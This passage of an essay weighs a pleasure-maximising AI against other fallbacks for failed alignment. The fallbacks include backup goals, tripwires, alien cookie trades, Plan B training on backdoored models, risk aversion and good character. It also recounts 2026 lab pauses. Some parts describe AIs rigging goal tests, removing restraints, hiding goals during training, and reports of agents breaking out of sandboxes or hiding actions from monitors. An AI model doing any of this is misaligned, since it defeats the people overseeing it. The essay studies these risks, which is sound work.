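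Company could turn out to be too expensive as well. Suppose that running one mind costs 1 unit of computing power, and that each mind needs a further 0.01 for every other mind it knows. A hundred isolated minds cost 100. A hundred minds who all know one another need 100 × 99 = 9,900 mental models of other people, so they cost

100 + 9,900 × 0.01 = 199.

The machine would keep minds apart unless company nearly doubled their pleasure, and it could probably increase the pleasure of isolated minds using fewer resources. Whether hedonium contained any friendships would therefore depend on facts about computing unrelated to the value of friendship.

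A critic of pleasure maximising imagines learning that the most efficient source of pleasure is a butterfly's excitement as it sips from a marigold, copied throughout the universe. The critic wouldn't want that universe. A hedonist might answer that pleasure requires consciousness, which requires memory, plans and changing beliefs, so hedonium would have to contain something like lives. Armstrong defended a version of this answer. The critic replies that if you would stop trying to raise national income once it no longer made people better off, you never cared about national income for its own sake. Likewise, if you would reject the butterfly loops, you care about something besides pleasure, even if such loops can't be built.

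The hedonist could say that pleasure counts only when it is part of a life. That excludes the loops, but the hedonist must justify the restriction, and the obvious justification is that lives contain something of value besides pleasure. A strict version of the rule might also exclude animals that feel pleasure but make no plans.

This objection can apply to the fallback. Hedonism about well-being says that pleasure is what makes a life go well for whoever lives it, and the experience machine thought experiment targets this claim. Hedonism about value says that pleasure makes the world better. Someone can accept the first claim but doubt that it applies to a moment of pleasure that belongs to no continuing person, because it isn't clear who benefits. If only lives can go well, and hedonium contains no lives, then a universe full of hedonium is worth no more than an empty one.

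Pain gives us a reason to doubt this conclusion. If the machine filled the universe with looped moments of agony, each too short to be part of a life, almost everyone would think this much worse than an empty universe, without first asking whether the agony belonged to a continuing person. If isolated pain is bad, it is natural to think isolated pleasure is good. The Epicurean view mentioned earlier would break this symmetry between pain and pleasure, since it holds that pleasure is at its best when pain is absent, and an empty universe has no pain to remove. Someone who rejects the symmetry has nothing to gain from the fallback, because hedonium would be no better than paperclips, and an error that reversed the sign of the AI's goal would still produce a universe of agony.

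## What else could serve as a fallback?

Hedonium may be better than an empty universe, but a pleasure goal is a good fallback only if nothing better is feasible. Writers on AI have suggested several other plans in case alignment to human volition fails. Many of these plans could leave people alive, and some require much less of the AI.

### A second goal in case the first one breaks

Caspar Oesterheld has proposed giving an AI a backup utility function, which it would use if its first one failed. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, an essay on preventing vast suffering caused by AI, summarises the idea and recommends that the backup be cautious rather than ambitious. For example, it could make the AI averse to risk, so that it would compromise with other powerful agents instead of fighting them. Such a goal would be safer but might achieve less of what people want.

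The designers can write both goals into a single function:

U = U₁ if the first goal passes a test, and U₂ if it fails.

An AI that cared only about U₁ would resist being switched to U₂, because it would expect to achieve less of U₁ afterwards. If the condition for switching is part of its goal, it has less reason to resist, but it may still care how the test comes out. If it expects to score 100 on U₁ and 10 on U₂, it has a reason to rig the test to pass, or to fail if the scores are reversed. Designers could make the scores equal, but then the AI would have no reason to keep the test working.

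The scheme works only if the test can detect the failure. Some failures are easy to detect, as when the program that extrapolates people's wishes crashes or never settles on an answer. But if the programmers' definition of human volition actually describes molecular smiley faces, the AI can follow it perfectly, so the test will find no failure and the backup will never take over. The essay lists testing for failure as an open problem. Gloor, who also suggests backup goals, adds that people with different values would have to agree on what counts as a failure.

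Suppose the first goal has a 60% chance of being wrong. The test catches a quarter of the wrong goals, and also raises a false alarm about 5% of the right ones. The chances are then

failure caught: 0.6 × 0.25 = 15%

failure missed: 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%

good goal abandoned: 0.4 × 0.05 = 2%.

False alarms would do fairly little harm if the AI's second goal were cautious, since people might still be around to correct them. If the second goal is to maximise pleasure, there is a 1 in 50 chance that the AI replaces humanity because of a false alarm.

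Shutting down seems the most cautious fallback goal, but designers would have to word it carefully. An AI whose overriding goal was to be switched off might blow up the world so that nobody could turn it back on, or build other AIs to check that it had stopped. It might also delay shutting down while it made sure the shutdown would succeed. If designers could avoid these problems, people would survive and could try again, but they would still have no protection from another developer's AI.

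### Avoiding the worst instead of aiming for the best

Gloor's fail-safe approach starts from how much has to go right for an AI to create a utopia. The right people have to build it first, find a way to give it good values and describe those values well. They may also need to solve some hard problems about how an AI should make decisions. If each of these four things has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is

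0.7⁴ ≈ 24%.

Gloor thinks it is easier to avoid the few worst futures than to achieve one very good one. He uses "fail-safe" to mean that precautions reduce the suffering an AI causes if people lose control of it.

He suggests that researchers compare ways of specifying an AI's values by how bad the result would be if they failed, and work on the one least likely to fail terribly. They could also find out which method of building AI would lead to the most suffering if the AI got out of control, and develop ways to interrupt systems built that way. For projects that take few precautions, he proposes "dummy goals" to use in early experiments. A dummy goal should be easy to program, interesting enough for researchers to measure their progress with it, and fairly harmless if the AI unexpectedly becomes superintelligent.

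It is difficult to find another goal that could serve as a fallback. An obvious candidate is to calculate as many digits of π as possible. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) gives this as an example of a goal that is fairly easy to program but unlikely to be safe. A superintelligence with this goal would turn the planet into computers and kill everyone. If the computers felt nothing, someone who cares only about suffering might call that a decent result, but few other people would. An AI that had to calculate only a million digits might leave us alone, or it might use everything it could reach to guard and recheck its answer. Gloor sees the same danger in a wireheading AI.

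*Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* lists several restraints that developers could add to an AI, whatever its main goal. They could train a separate network to recognise actions that would lead to great suffering and shut the AI down, or make the AI ask for approval before it creates beings that can feel. They could also set tripwires, which are tempting opportunities to do something forbidden. For instance, the AI might see an apparent chance to get internet access by extortion, and trying it would shut the AI down.

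The essay recommends combining many such measures, since any one of them may fail. If five independent measures each have a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%.

The tripwires are unlikely to be independent, because a superintelligence that can recognise one can probably recognise the rest. It also has a reason to remove anything that gets in the way of its main goal. The essay suggests taking away that reason by building the restraints into the goal itself. This brings back some of the danger of a pleasure goal, because an AI whose goal includes a penalty for suffering would seek suffering if the sign of the penalty flipped. A separate detector is safer in this respect, because if its sign flipped, it would start by shutting down an AI that was doing nothing wrong, and somebody would notice.

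The fail-safe approach doesn't guarantee a good future, or even that anyone survives, but it has the great advantage that hardly anyone objects to it. Gloor expects people with almost any value system to consider these measures good or at worst harmless, whereas many people would fight a project to build a pleasure maximiser.

### Following the lead of other civilisations

Bostrom proposed a fallback called the "Hail Mary", in which the AI would follow the lead of superintelligent AIs that may exist elsewhere in a very large universe. Some of their makers may have solved alignment, and some of those makers may have had values close to ours.

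In the original version, the AI would copy the physical structures that it thinks alien AIs build. It would then need to know which copies are close enough. A crude physical measure would wrongly rate a large person as more similar to a cylinder of the same size and mass than to a small person. In a later version, the AI imagines that an alien AI receives a message asking for a program to run here, and then runs whatever program it thinks the alien AI would send. That program might carry out the wishes of the civilisation that asked, or it might pursue the alien AI's own goals. Before the AI has a model of the world, programmers would have to tell it how to find alien minds in that model.

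Bostrom's newer idea, value porosity, relies on acausal trade, in which two agents that can't communicate still cooperate because each can predict what the other will do. Our AI would want something it can't provide itself but each alien AI can provide using very few resources. Bostrom calls this a "cookie" and suggests a small data file. An alien AI that worked out what our AI wanted could make a cookie, and in return our AI would do some of what the alien AI wants here. If the alien AI wished us well, it could have our AI look after the people on Earth without itself knowing anything about them.

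Developers could add this desire to whatever main goal they try to install. When the main goal's score, U₁, is zero or more, Bostrom's formula is

U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂.

Here U₂ measures, from 0 to 1, how many alien AIs have made a cookie, and γ sets how much that matters. The tiny number ε makes the AI care about cookies even if U₁ is zero. A second formula covers negative scores.

Suppose the developers wanted U₁ to be CEV but accidentally built a paperclip maximiser, which can reach 10¹¹ galaxies. With γ = 0.1, persuading 1% of alien AIs to make a cookie multiplies its score by

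1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.001.

It would therefore give up as much as a thousandth of its galaxies, or 10⁸, in return. Suppose the alien AIs get only 1% of the benefit of this trade, only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and those values have only 1% of the influence within that group. That still leaves

10⁸ × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 100 galaxies

for our benefit. Bostrom's own result is a thousand galaxies, because he lets the AI trade away 10⁹, which his formula would allow only with γ = 1. The slip hardly affects his argument, since a hundred galaxies would be plenty.

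The cookie is hard to specify. It has to be easy for us to program and easy for a superintelligence to guess, but hard for a civilisation like ours to make by accident. Bostrom explains why we can't limit the recipe to AIs from human-like civilisations by basing it on the human genome. In a small universe, probably nobody else has our DNA, so nobody could guess the recipe. In a universe big enough for somebody to share it, other AIs would want cookies based on almost every other genome, so any alien AI could make a cookie from a random genome and find another AI that wants it.

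It is also hard to decide how to count the cookies. If U₂ is the share of all regions of space that contain a cookie, and only one region in 10²⁰⁰ contains a superintelligence, then alien AIs can barely change U₂ and our AI will ignore them. If U₂ is instead the share of superintelligences that make a cookie, an alien AI can gain influence by copying itself. Bostrom suggests counting only AIs that arose independently, but then each has a reason to stop new ones from arising. Our AI might also refuse to do anything in return for cookies that it expects alien AIs to make anyway for others.

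This fallback depends on more unsettled questions than any other. If there are no alien AIs, or if acausal trade doesn't work, the paperclip maximiser carries on as before. If most alien AIs don't care about us, it will serve them instead, and an alien AI that enjoyed cruelty could trade for some to happen here. But a data file is much easier to define than pleasure, and a mistake about it does less damage, since flipping the sign of U₂ would only make the AI dislike cookies.

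### Training language models to fail less badly

Backup utility functions and porous values are both designs for an AI with a utility function that programmers can edit, which present systems don't have. Stastny (2025) considers the language models that companies train. In *Plan B*, a talk about a then-unpublished paper, he asks whether developers could give better properties to a model that remains misaligned. He recommends Lukas Finnveden's post *Backup Plans & Cooperative AI* on which properties to choose. His own list includes an absence of spiteful or sadistic goals, porous values, and particular ways of making decisions, but he is very uncertain about what would help.

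Stastny gives several reasons why partly influencing a misaligned AI's goals might be easier than aligning it, in response to the objection that anyone who can do the first should just do the second. An AI might behave well during training only so that it can pursue its own goal later. Almost any long-term goal would give it the same reason to behave well, so training has little effect on whether it wants only paperclips or also wants to hurt others, and a small intervention might decide which. Such an AI also uses much of the same machinery for its good behaviour and its hidden plans, so training that changes one may change the other. And since lying about everything is risky, it might hide only some of its goals and leave the rest open to training.

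Stastny's first experiment was deliberately silly. He trained GPT-3.5 to reply "MEOW MEOW MEOW" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Then he trained it to answer ordinary requests in lowercase, without showing it the trigger. Many people he asked expected this to have no effect on the hidden behaviour. In some versions, the second round of training destroyed it. In a version where the model reasoned in writing first, it still gave the meow reply every time it saw the trigger, but about half the time in lowercase, which it had never done before. Stastny admitted that letter case wouldn't matter if an AI were killing us.

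For the main experiment, his team trained three open models, with roughly 8, 22 and 32 billion parameters, to give useful answers to dangerous requests, such as how to make a bomb, when a trigger was present, and to refuse otherwise. The team then retrained the models without the trigger, on comparisons that ranked refusing above a useless answer and a useless answer above a useful one. They also trained the models to keep helping with harmless requests. Each round used about 3,000 to 5,000 examples.

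Ordinary safety training, which only taught the models to refuse, had almost no effect when the trigger appeared. The Plan B training greatly reduced the number of very harmful answers, though a few remained. The models gave worse instructions rather than refusing much more often. The training also helped against several jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. The models did about as well as before on two general tests. The one drawback was that they refused slightly less often overall, usually giving a useless answer instead. Stastny wants developers to test this thoroughly before they use the method.

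Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, suggested a control in which the second-best answer was a refusal in German. This worked well at first, apparently because the team had used the same stock sentence for every refusal, and the models gave a sudden switch to German such a low probability that the training damaged the hidden behaviour generally. When the team replaced the stock sentence with more varied refusals, Plan B did better than the German control. Results in this field can evidently depend on details unrelated to the idea being tested.

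The experiment shows that training can change how a hidden behaviour works without removing it. However, the researchers had planted that behaviour themselves, and a model trained to react to a trigger may be very different from one with plans of its own. Stastny expects that the model would become resistant if someone repeated the harmful training after each round of Plan B. His team hadn't tested whether the method could make a model less spiteful, which is closer to what he cares about, and he had no follow-up work planned.

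People also disagree about what to call the result. Some of Stastny's colleagues and listeners thought it was simply alignment research, since a method that makes a model less harmful might eventually make it harmless. *Training with Honeypots*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, gives this reading some support. It uses answers that automated judges often flag as harmful but would be of little practical use to an attacker. Training with them reduced both how much damage harmful answers did and how often the models gave them.

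*A Plan 'B' for AI safety* tries to give a model a positive attachment to biology by fine-tuning a small Llama model to value biological approaches to technical problems more than synthetic ones. The hope is that a powerful misaligned AI with this preference would keep living things around to study and use. The paper calls this undesirable but probably better than an AI that puts no value on biology. I would be less confident about that, since laboratories value mice for research and still harm them.

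### Paying an AI not to rebel

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that each extra unit of resources matters less to them than the one before. An AI whose utility is the square root of its money, for example, would prefer a certain $40 (utility √40 ≈ 6.3) to a 50% chance of $100 (expected utility 0.5 × √100 = 5), even though the gamble is worth $50 on average. An aligned AI of this kind would still be useful, and people could often pay a misaligned one not to rebel, because it would prefer a modest payment to a small chance of taking over.

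The AI would need to be very averse to risk for this to work when the prize is the universe. Suppose a rebellion has a 10% chance of winning 10¹¹ galaxies. With the square-root rule, it is worth

0.1 × √10¹¹ ≈ 31,600 = √10⁹,

so people would have to offer a billion galaxies. If the AI's utility levels off instead, say as *x*/(1 + *x*) for *x* galaxies, then one galaxy is worth 0.5 and the rebellion only about 0.1. The same AI would demand 99 galaxies if its chance of winning were 99%. Payment therefore works best while an AI is still weak enough to fear failure, and the AI must believe that people will keep their side of the bargain.

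Developers also have to train risk aversion with small stakes, because they can't let an AI practise with real opportunities to take over the world. They could use fake opportunities, but a clever AI might recognise them as fake, and nobody knows whether caution about small sums of money would extend to resources on the scale of galaxies. Still, being wrong about a risk-averse AI is much safer than being wrong about a pleasure maximiser, because risk aversion, if it works, doesn't require anyone to lose control of the future.

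### Good character as insurance

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have, treats good character as insurance in case human oversight fails. If people could no longer correct a model, they would still want it to treat them decently. This approach doesn't need a formula for decency, since language models already learn about decent people from human writing.

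This fallback needs training that changes the model's values as well as its behaviour, and the evidence on whether training can do that is mixed. Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that further training can restore a model's character as well as damage it, but a model that had only learned to look decent would do as well in training as one that was decent.

How much the insurance is worth depends on whether character and oversight fail together. If each has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail in

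0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

of cases. If both fail for the same reason, such as an AI that has learned to deceive the people who train it, the chance stays near 10%. There is also no experience of how a character learned from human lives would behave with the power to rearrange galaxies.

Good character has a clear advantage over pleasure as a fallback. A decent AI that was wrong about what people wanted would probably listen when they objected, while a pleasure maximiser would treat their objections as an obstacle. But an AI that was almost decent could still be a near miss, in which a small error in an AI's values leads to a very bad outcome.

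### Pleasure mixed with human preferences

People who want some of the benefits of a pleasure goal don't have to make pleasure the only goal. Armstrong suggests having an AI maximise

*q*U + (1 − *q*)V,

where U measures how well it satisfies people's preferences, V measures pleasure, and *q* is a number between 0 and 1. He thinks that most values of *q* would be adequate.

A good reason to agree with him is that many human preferences take few resources to satisfy. Suppose U and V each range from 0 to 1, a billionth of the reachable universe is enough to satisfy people completely, and pleasure rises in proportion to the resources spent on it. Giving people their billionth adds *q* to the total and subtracts (1 − *q*)/10⁹ for the lost pleasure, so the AI will do it whenever *q* is more than about a billionth. Once people have everything they want, it will use the rest for pleasure, so *q*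 = 0.01 and *q* = 0.99 lead to almost the same world.

The result changes if human preferences have no such limit. Some people might always want more, or might want there to be no hedonium anywhere. If U also rises in proportion to resources, and people get a share *x*, the total is

*qx* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *x*).

The AI will then give people everything if *q* is above one half and nothing if it is below, so a tiny change in *q* near one half can switch the outcome. Bostrom thinks at least some parts of human values are easy to satisfy with limited resources, but hedonistic utilitarianism isn't.

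The scales of U and V also matter. If the designers left V as a count of happy lives, which could reach 10⁵⁸, while U still stopped at 1, the billionth would be worth 10⁴⁹ lives' worth of pleasure. The AI would then spare people only if 1 − *q* were below about 10⁻⁴⁹. The designers also need to define U, which brings back the difficulty of human volition. With a careless definition, the AI could satisfy people by rewiring them to want very little, which would serve both halves of its goal.

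Bostrom makes a more general case for mixing goals, which he calls utility diversification. Suppose we want a world full of things like ducks but don't know whether that means things that walk like ducks or quack like ducks. Choosing one at random gives a 50% chance of a worthless universe. If the AI's goal includes both, it may find something that does both well. Designers with two plausible definitions of pleasure could combine them in the same way. Bostrom adds that every component should be neutral at worst, so that a mistaken one only wastes part of the universe. Maximising pleasure meets this condition, but if a sign error made the AI maximise suffering instead, its goal would be about as far from neutral as possible.

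### Hedonium with a human preserve

Bostrom has also described a compromise in which the AI turns nearly all of the reachable universe into hedonium and keeps a small preserve for humans. If the preserve is our galaxy and there are 10¹¹ galaxies within reach, the hedonist gives up

1 / 10¹¹ = 0.000000001%

of the total. With about 10¹¹ stars in each galaxy, keeping only the Sun would reduce this to one part in 10²².

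Measured in lives, the sacrifice looks larger. One part in 10¹¹ of 10⁵⁸ lives is 10⁴⁷, vastly more than the number of people who have ever lived. But a total utilitarian should still accept it if it makes success even slightly more likely. Suppose that a project to build a pure pleasure maximiser has a 10% chance of success. The preserve is worth including if it raises that chance by more than

0.1 × 10⁻¹¹ = 10⁻¹²,

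or one in a trillion. Since people would be much less likely to fight a project that let them live, it almost certainly would.

For people who care mainly about their own lives, families and societies, one galaxy may be nearly as good as the whole universe. *Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, similarly argues that when different resources matter for different human values, each resource is likely to go to the values it matters most for, and ought to. How well such a compromise works depends on what people want. Someone who can't bear the thought of distant galaxies full of hedonium would lose a great deal, and a hedonist who can't tolerate any suffering on Earth would object to a preserve where people are free to hurt one another.

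On paper, the compromise is much better than pure hedonium for almost everyone. But the compromise has to be part of the AI's goal, because an AI whose only goal was pleasure would break any promise to leave our galaxy alone as soon as it was strong enough to do so safely. Developers would have to define the preserve's borders, the people inside it, and what the AI may do to protect them. The AI would also have to stay outside the borders even when crossing them would produce more pleasure. GPT-6 Astra showed that developers can't yet rely on an AI to keep to much simpler limits.

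A group that could make an AI reliably respect a border around one galaxy would also have other options. It could perhaps build an AI that respects the border and does nothing else, or one that uses its power only to stop other dangerous AIs while people keep working on alignment. A convinced hedonist would still want the hedonium, but someone looking only for a fallback would have little reason to ask for it.

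The following table compares the pure pleasure goal with the alternatives.

| Fallback | What the AI should do | What people must solve first | How it fails | Do people survive if it works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pleasure goal | Maximise pleasure minus pain | How to define pleasure and instil the goal | Empty happiness, or agony if the sign flips | Probably not |
| Backup utility function | Switch to a cautious goal if the first one fails | How to detect failure | A wrong goal looks right, so the AI never switches | Depends on the second goal |
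| Fail-safe measures | Avoid causing vast suffering | How to recognise suffering and stop the AI removing its restraints | The AI gets round the restraints | Not necessarily |
| Hail Mary with porous values | Do favours for alien AIs that make cookies | Whether acausal trade works, and what the cookie should be | No alien AIs trade, or none of them care about us | Possibly |
| Plan B training | Misbehave in less harmful ways | Which properties help, and whether they last | The training doesn't affect real misalignment | Depends on the property |
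| Risk aversion | Accept a modest payment instead of rebelling | How to make caution extend to enormous stakes | The AI is confident of winning | Yes |
| Good character | Treat people decently without oversight | How to train values as well as behaviour | Character and oversight fail together | Probably |
| Preferences plus pleasure | Maximise *q*U + (1 − *q*)V | How to define both and put them on comparable scales | The AI rewires people, or one goal takes everything | Yes, if their preferences need few resources |
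| Hedonium with a preserve | Fill the universe with pleasure but leave humans a small part | How to define pleasure and the preserve, and make the AI respect its borders | The AI takes the preserve too | Yes |

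## When would launching one be the best choice left?

A group that could carry out one of the gentler plans would have little reason to launch a pure pleasure maximiser. If it couldn't, it would have to choose between launching one and waiting in the hope that somebody solves alignment in time. A simple model shows what the choice depends on.

### A model with invented numbers

Let *p* be the chance that the pleasure goal takes hold, and *H* the value of the hedonium that follows. Let *q* be the chance that the AI pursues the reversed goal, and *S* how bad that would be. Every other result of a launch, such as empty happiness, counts as zero, and so does an ordinary unaligned AI. Launching is then worth

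*pH* − *qS*.

If the group waits, alignment to human volition succeeds with a chance of *a* and leads to a future worth *A*. Otherwise an unaligned AI takes over, so waiting is worth

*aA*.

Nobody knows any of these values, so this example uses invented ones, with *p* = 0.05, *q* = 0.01 and *a* = 0.2. Three people accept these chances but disagree about what is good. A hedonist thinks an aligned future would be only a tenth as good as hedonium. A pluralist, who values friendship, knowledge and freedom as well as pleasure, thinks hedonium would be only a twentieth as good as an aligned future. The third person agrees with the hedonist about pleasure but gives suffering ten times the weight.

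| | *H* | *S* | *A* | Launching | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | 100 | 100 | 10 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 2 |
| Pluralist | 5 | 100 | 100 | 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 | 20 |
| Weighs suffering tenfold | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 − 10 = −5 | 2 |

The hedonist launches and the other two wait. If waiting were impossible, the other two would both let the unaligned AI take over rather than launch, because they assign takeover a value of zero and launching a negative value. The pluralist's choice is striking because the fallback is supposed to help pluralists, yet they reject it even when they can't wait.

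Launching beats doing nothing only if *p*/*q* is greater than *S*/*H*. With these numbers *p*/*q* is 5, which is high enough for the hedonist, who needs more than 1, but not for the person who weighs suffering tenfold, who needs more than 10, or the pluralist, who needs more than 20. Someone could reasonably think that a reversed goal is much less likely than 1%. If *q* is 0.0001, launching beats doing nothing for the pluralist, with a value of 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. But waiting is still better unless *a* is below 0.0024, or about 1 in 400.

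The hedonist's choice depends on the guess that *A* is 10. If an aligned future were more than a fifth as good as hedonium, waiting would be worth more than 4. The forum discussion *What's the argument for why an AI future will create lots of* value gives a reason to expect an aligned future to be that good. One contributor thinks that most of the hedonistic value we can expect will come from people who are at least partly sympathetic to hedonistic utilitarianism, and that humans are more likely than AIs to hold those values.

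The calculation changes if unaligned AIs would create as much value as aligned ones, a possibility that *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* leaves open. Suppose both would lead to a future worth 10. Waiting for alignment then gains the hedonist nothing. A launch has a 6% chance of replacing that future with hedonium or its opposite, so it gains

4 − 0.06 × 10 = 3.4.

A hedonist who is optimistic about unaligned AIs therefore has less reason to wait, though also slightly less reason to launch.

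### Uncertainty about what is good

Few people are certain that hedonism is true or that it is false. Suppose someone gives the hedonist's view a probability of *c* and the pluralist's view the rest. They could weigh each view's numbers by its probability, as they would with uncertainty about facts. Launching then wins if

4*c* − 0.75(1 − *c*) > 2*c* + 20(1 − *c*),

which requires *c* to be above 91%. Someone who is 90% sure of hedonism should wait, because launching gains only 2 if the hedonist is right and loses 20.75 if the pluralist is.

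This calculation treats one unit of the hedonist's value as equal to one unit of the pluralist's, which neither theory justifies. Forethought distinguishes unbounded views, on which value can grow without limit, from bounded ones. A hedonist with an unbounded view might say that far more is at stake in a universe of hedonium than a pluralist can recognise, and multiply all the hedonist values in the calculation by 1,000. Launching would then win as soon as *c* passed 1%, so a theory that almost nobody believes could determine what everyone should do just because its numbers are large.

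One way to prevent this is to rescale each theory so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. If the options are launching, waiting and doing nothing, the hedonist gives launching 1 and waiting 0.5, while the pluralist gives them 0 and 1. Launching then wins if *c* is above two thirds. But under this method, no decision can matter more than another on any theory. The result also depends on which other options are listed. Adding a fourth option, which the hedonist values at 40 and the pluralist at 0, would shrink the hedonist's scores for launching and waiting to 0.1 and 0.05. Someone would then have to be 95% sure of hedonism to prefer launching to waiting, although neither of those options has changed.

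A person could also ignore the scales and act on whichever theory seems most likely, which means launching at 51% confidence in a theory that favours it. That avoids the comparison but treats a small loss and a catastrophe alike. Since defensible methods put the threshold anywhere from 1% to 95%, moral uncertainty doesn't settle whether to launch. It does give a reason to value time, because someone who waits may learn more about ethics while they can still act on it, which they couldn't do after launching.

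### Who could know that alignment had failed?

A group that plans to launch first needs to decide what event or evidence would trigger the launch. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) suspect that people could solve alignment given enough time and effort, though they don't predict that this will happen. If they are right, alignment would fail for good only if someone else's unaligned AI arrived first. The group would therefore have to predict when that AI will arrive, how powerful it will be and what goals it will have. A rival's system that looks dangerous might turn out to be decent, or too weak to take over.

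A mistake could last a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI-run institution that dominated the world could keep pursuing the same goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It could store copies of the goal in many places, correct digital errors, and consult a freshly reset copy of the original AI whenever a new situation raised doubts.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. He thinks the driver should stop the car. A group keeping a pleasure maximiser as a fallback would be planning to jump out just before the edge, but it couldn't see the edge either.

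How much warning the group expects matters a great deal, because a group that waits might still be able to launch later, which the simple model ignores. Let *w* be the chance that, if alignment fails, the group finds out in time. For the hedonist, waiting is then worth

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × *w* × 4 = 2 + 3.2*w*,

which is more than 4 if *w* is above 0.625. Even the hedonist should wait if a timely warning is fairly likely. But an unaligned AI that hid its intentions until it could seize power would give no warning. A hedonist who expects that has a reason to launch early, at a time when other people may still be making progress on alignment.

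The danger grows if several groups have a fallback ready. Suppose ten groups each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that all is lost, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them launches by mistake is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The most pessimistic group would decide for everybody, however careful the other nine were.

### Two laboratories that waited

In 2026 two leading AI companies showed that developers can hold back for a while. OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and was keeping its largest planned run on hold for longer. It cited a July incident involving its agents and the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that its Astra model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. OpenAI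 used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, which needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after the model that was supposed to train offline reached the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and used them to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had also found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.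 OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

Anthropic then delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that no incident prompted the delay, that staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Outsiders can't easily check the delay because, as Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date. Its writer still believes the company changed its schedule in some way, because Anthropic mentioned the delay in its filing for a stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

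These pauses lasted days or weeks, and solving alignment may take far longer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and so probably an international agreement. He would pause now and try hard to negotiate one with China. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. On this view, *a* depends heavily on diplomacy, so a group can't estimate it from the state of alignment research alone.

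For a total utilitarian, the delay itself hardly matters. One forum commenter supposed that the universe has 15 billion useful years left and that waiting 20 years makes an unaligned AI one percentage point less likely. On those figures, waiting gains the equivalent of about 150 million years of utopia and loses about 20. It would be worthwhile even if it improved the odds by only two in a billion. Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay loses 10¹⁴ potential lives is therefore no reason to launch a risky AI when more time would make a good outcome even slightly more likely.

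Anthropic and OpenAI have both said what they would do if alignment looked too hard, and neither mentions launching a fallback. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. In *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Anews (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. A pleasure maximiser would take away that control even if it worked perfectly, so a company that kept this promise could not use the fallback. However, the promises are voluntary, and stopping would not protect anyone from a developer who had made no such promise.

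OpenAI wants companies to agree on a first threshold for more powerful systems, based on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A trigger for pausing is much easier to choose than one for launching, because a company that pauses on a false alarm loses a few weeks and can then start again.

### What preparing a fallback would do

Preparing a fallback could make alignment more likely to fail. If failure seemed less terrible, some funders and researchers might put less effort into alignment. Insurers call this moral hazard, as when a driver with full cover takes less care.

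For the pluralist, a small drop in the chance of alignment would cancel the fallback's benefit. Suppose the fallback were perfect, with *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, and the group used it only after alignment failed. It would then add 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the 20 that waiting is worth. That gain would vanish if the existence of the fallback lowered the chance of alignment from 20% to just under 16%. If *p* were 0.05, with still no risk of a reversed goal (*q* = 0), the fallback would add only 0.2, and a fall from 20% to 19.8% would cancel it.

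The moral hazard might be tiny in practice. Most people who work on alignment want to survive, so a fallback that would probably kill them is unlikely to make them put less effort into alignment. The worry is greater for gentler fallbacks, such as an AI with good character, which people might be comfortable relying on.

Conflict seems more serious. In the 2021 debate about utilitarian AI, the participant who wanted a bargain among all of humanity compared such a project to an enemy army. This reaction is easy to understand from the model, where a launch that leaves the hedonist 2 better off than waiting leaves the pluralist 20.75 worse off. The pluralist would therefore put far more effort into preventing the launch than the hedonist should put into carrying it out. A promise to launch only as a last resort wouldn't reassure many people, because outsiders can't audit even a six-week delay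 in training, and the group alone would decide when that point had come.

Hedonists who expected opposition would probably work faster and in secret, which could start the kind of race that Tomasik's reader warned about. Amodei acknowledges a similar tension at Anthropic, where being the leading company gives it more influence over safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. A launch-first group would face a worse version of this problem, because its plan would require one of the world's most powerful AIs, and building it might bring forward the unaligned AI the group feared.

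### Research without a launch

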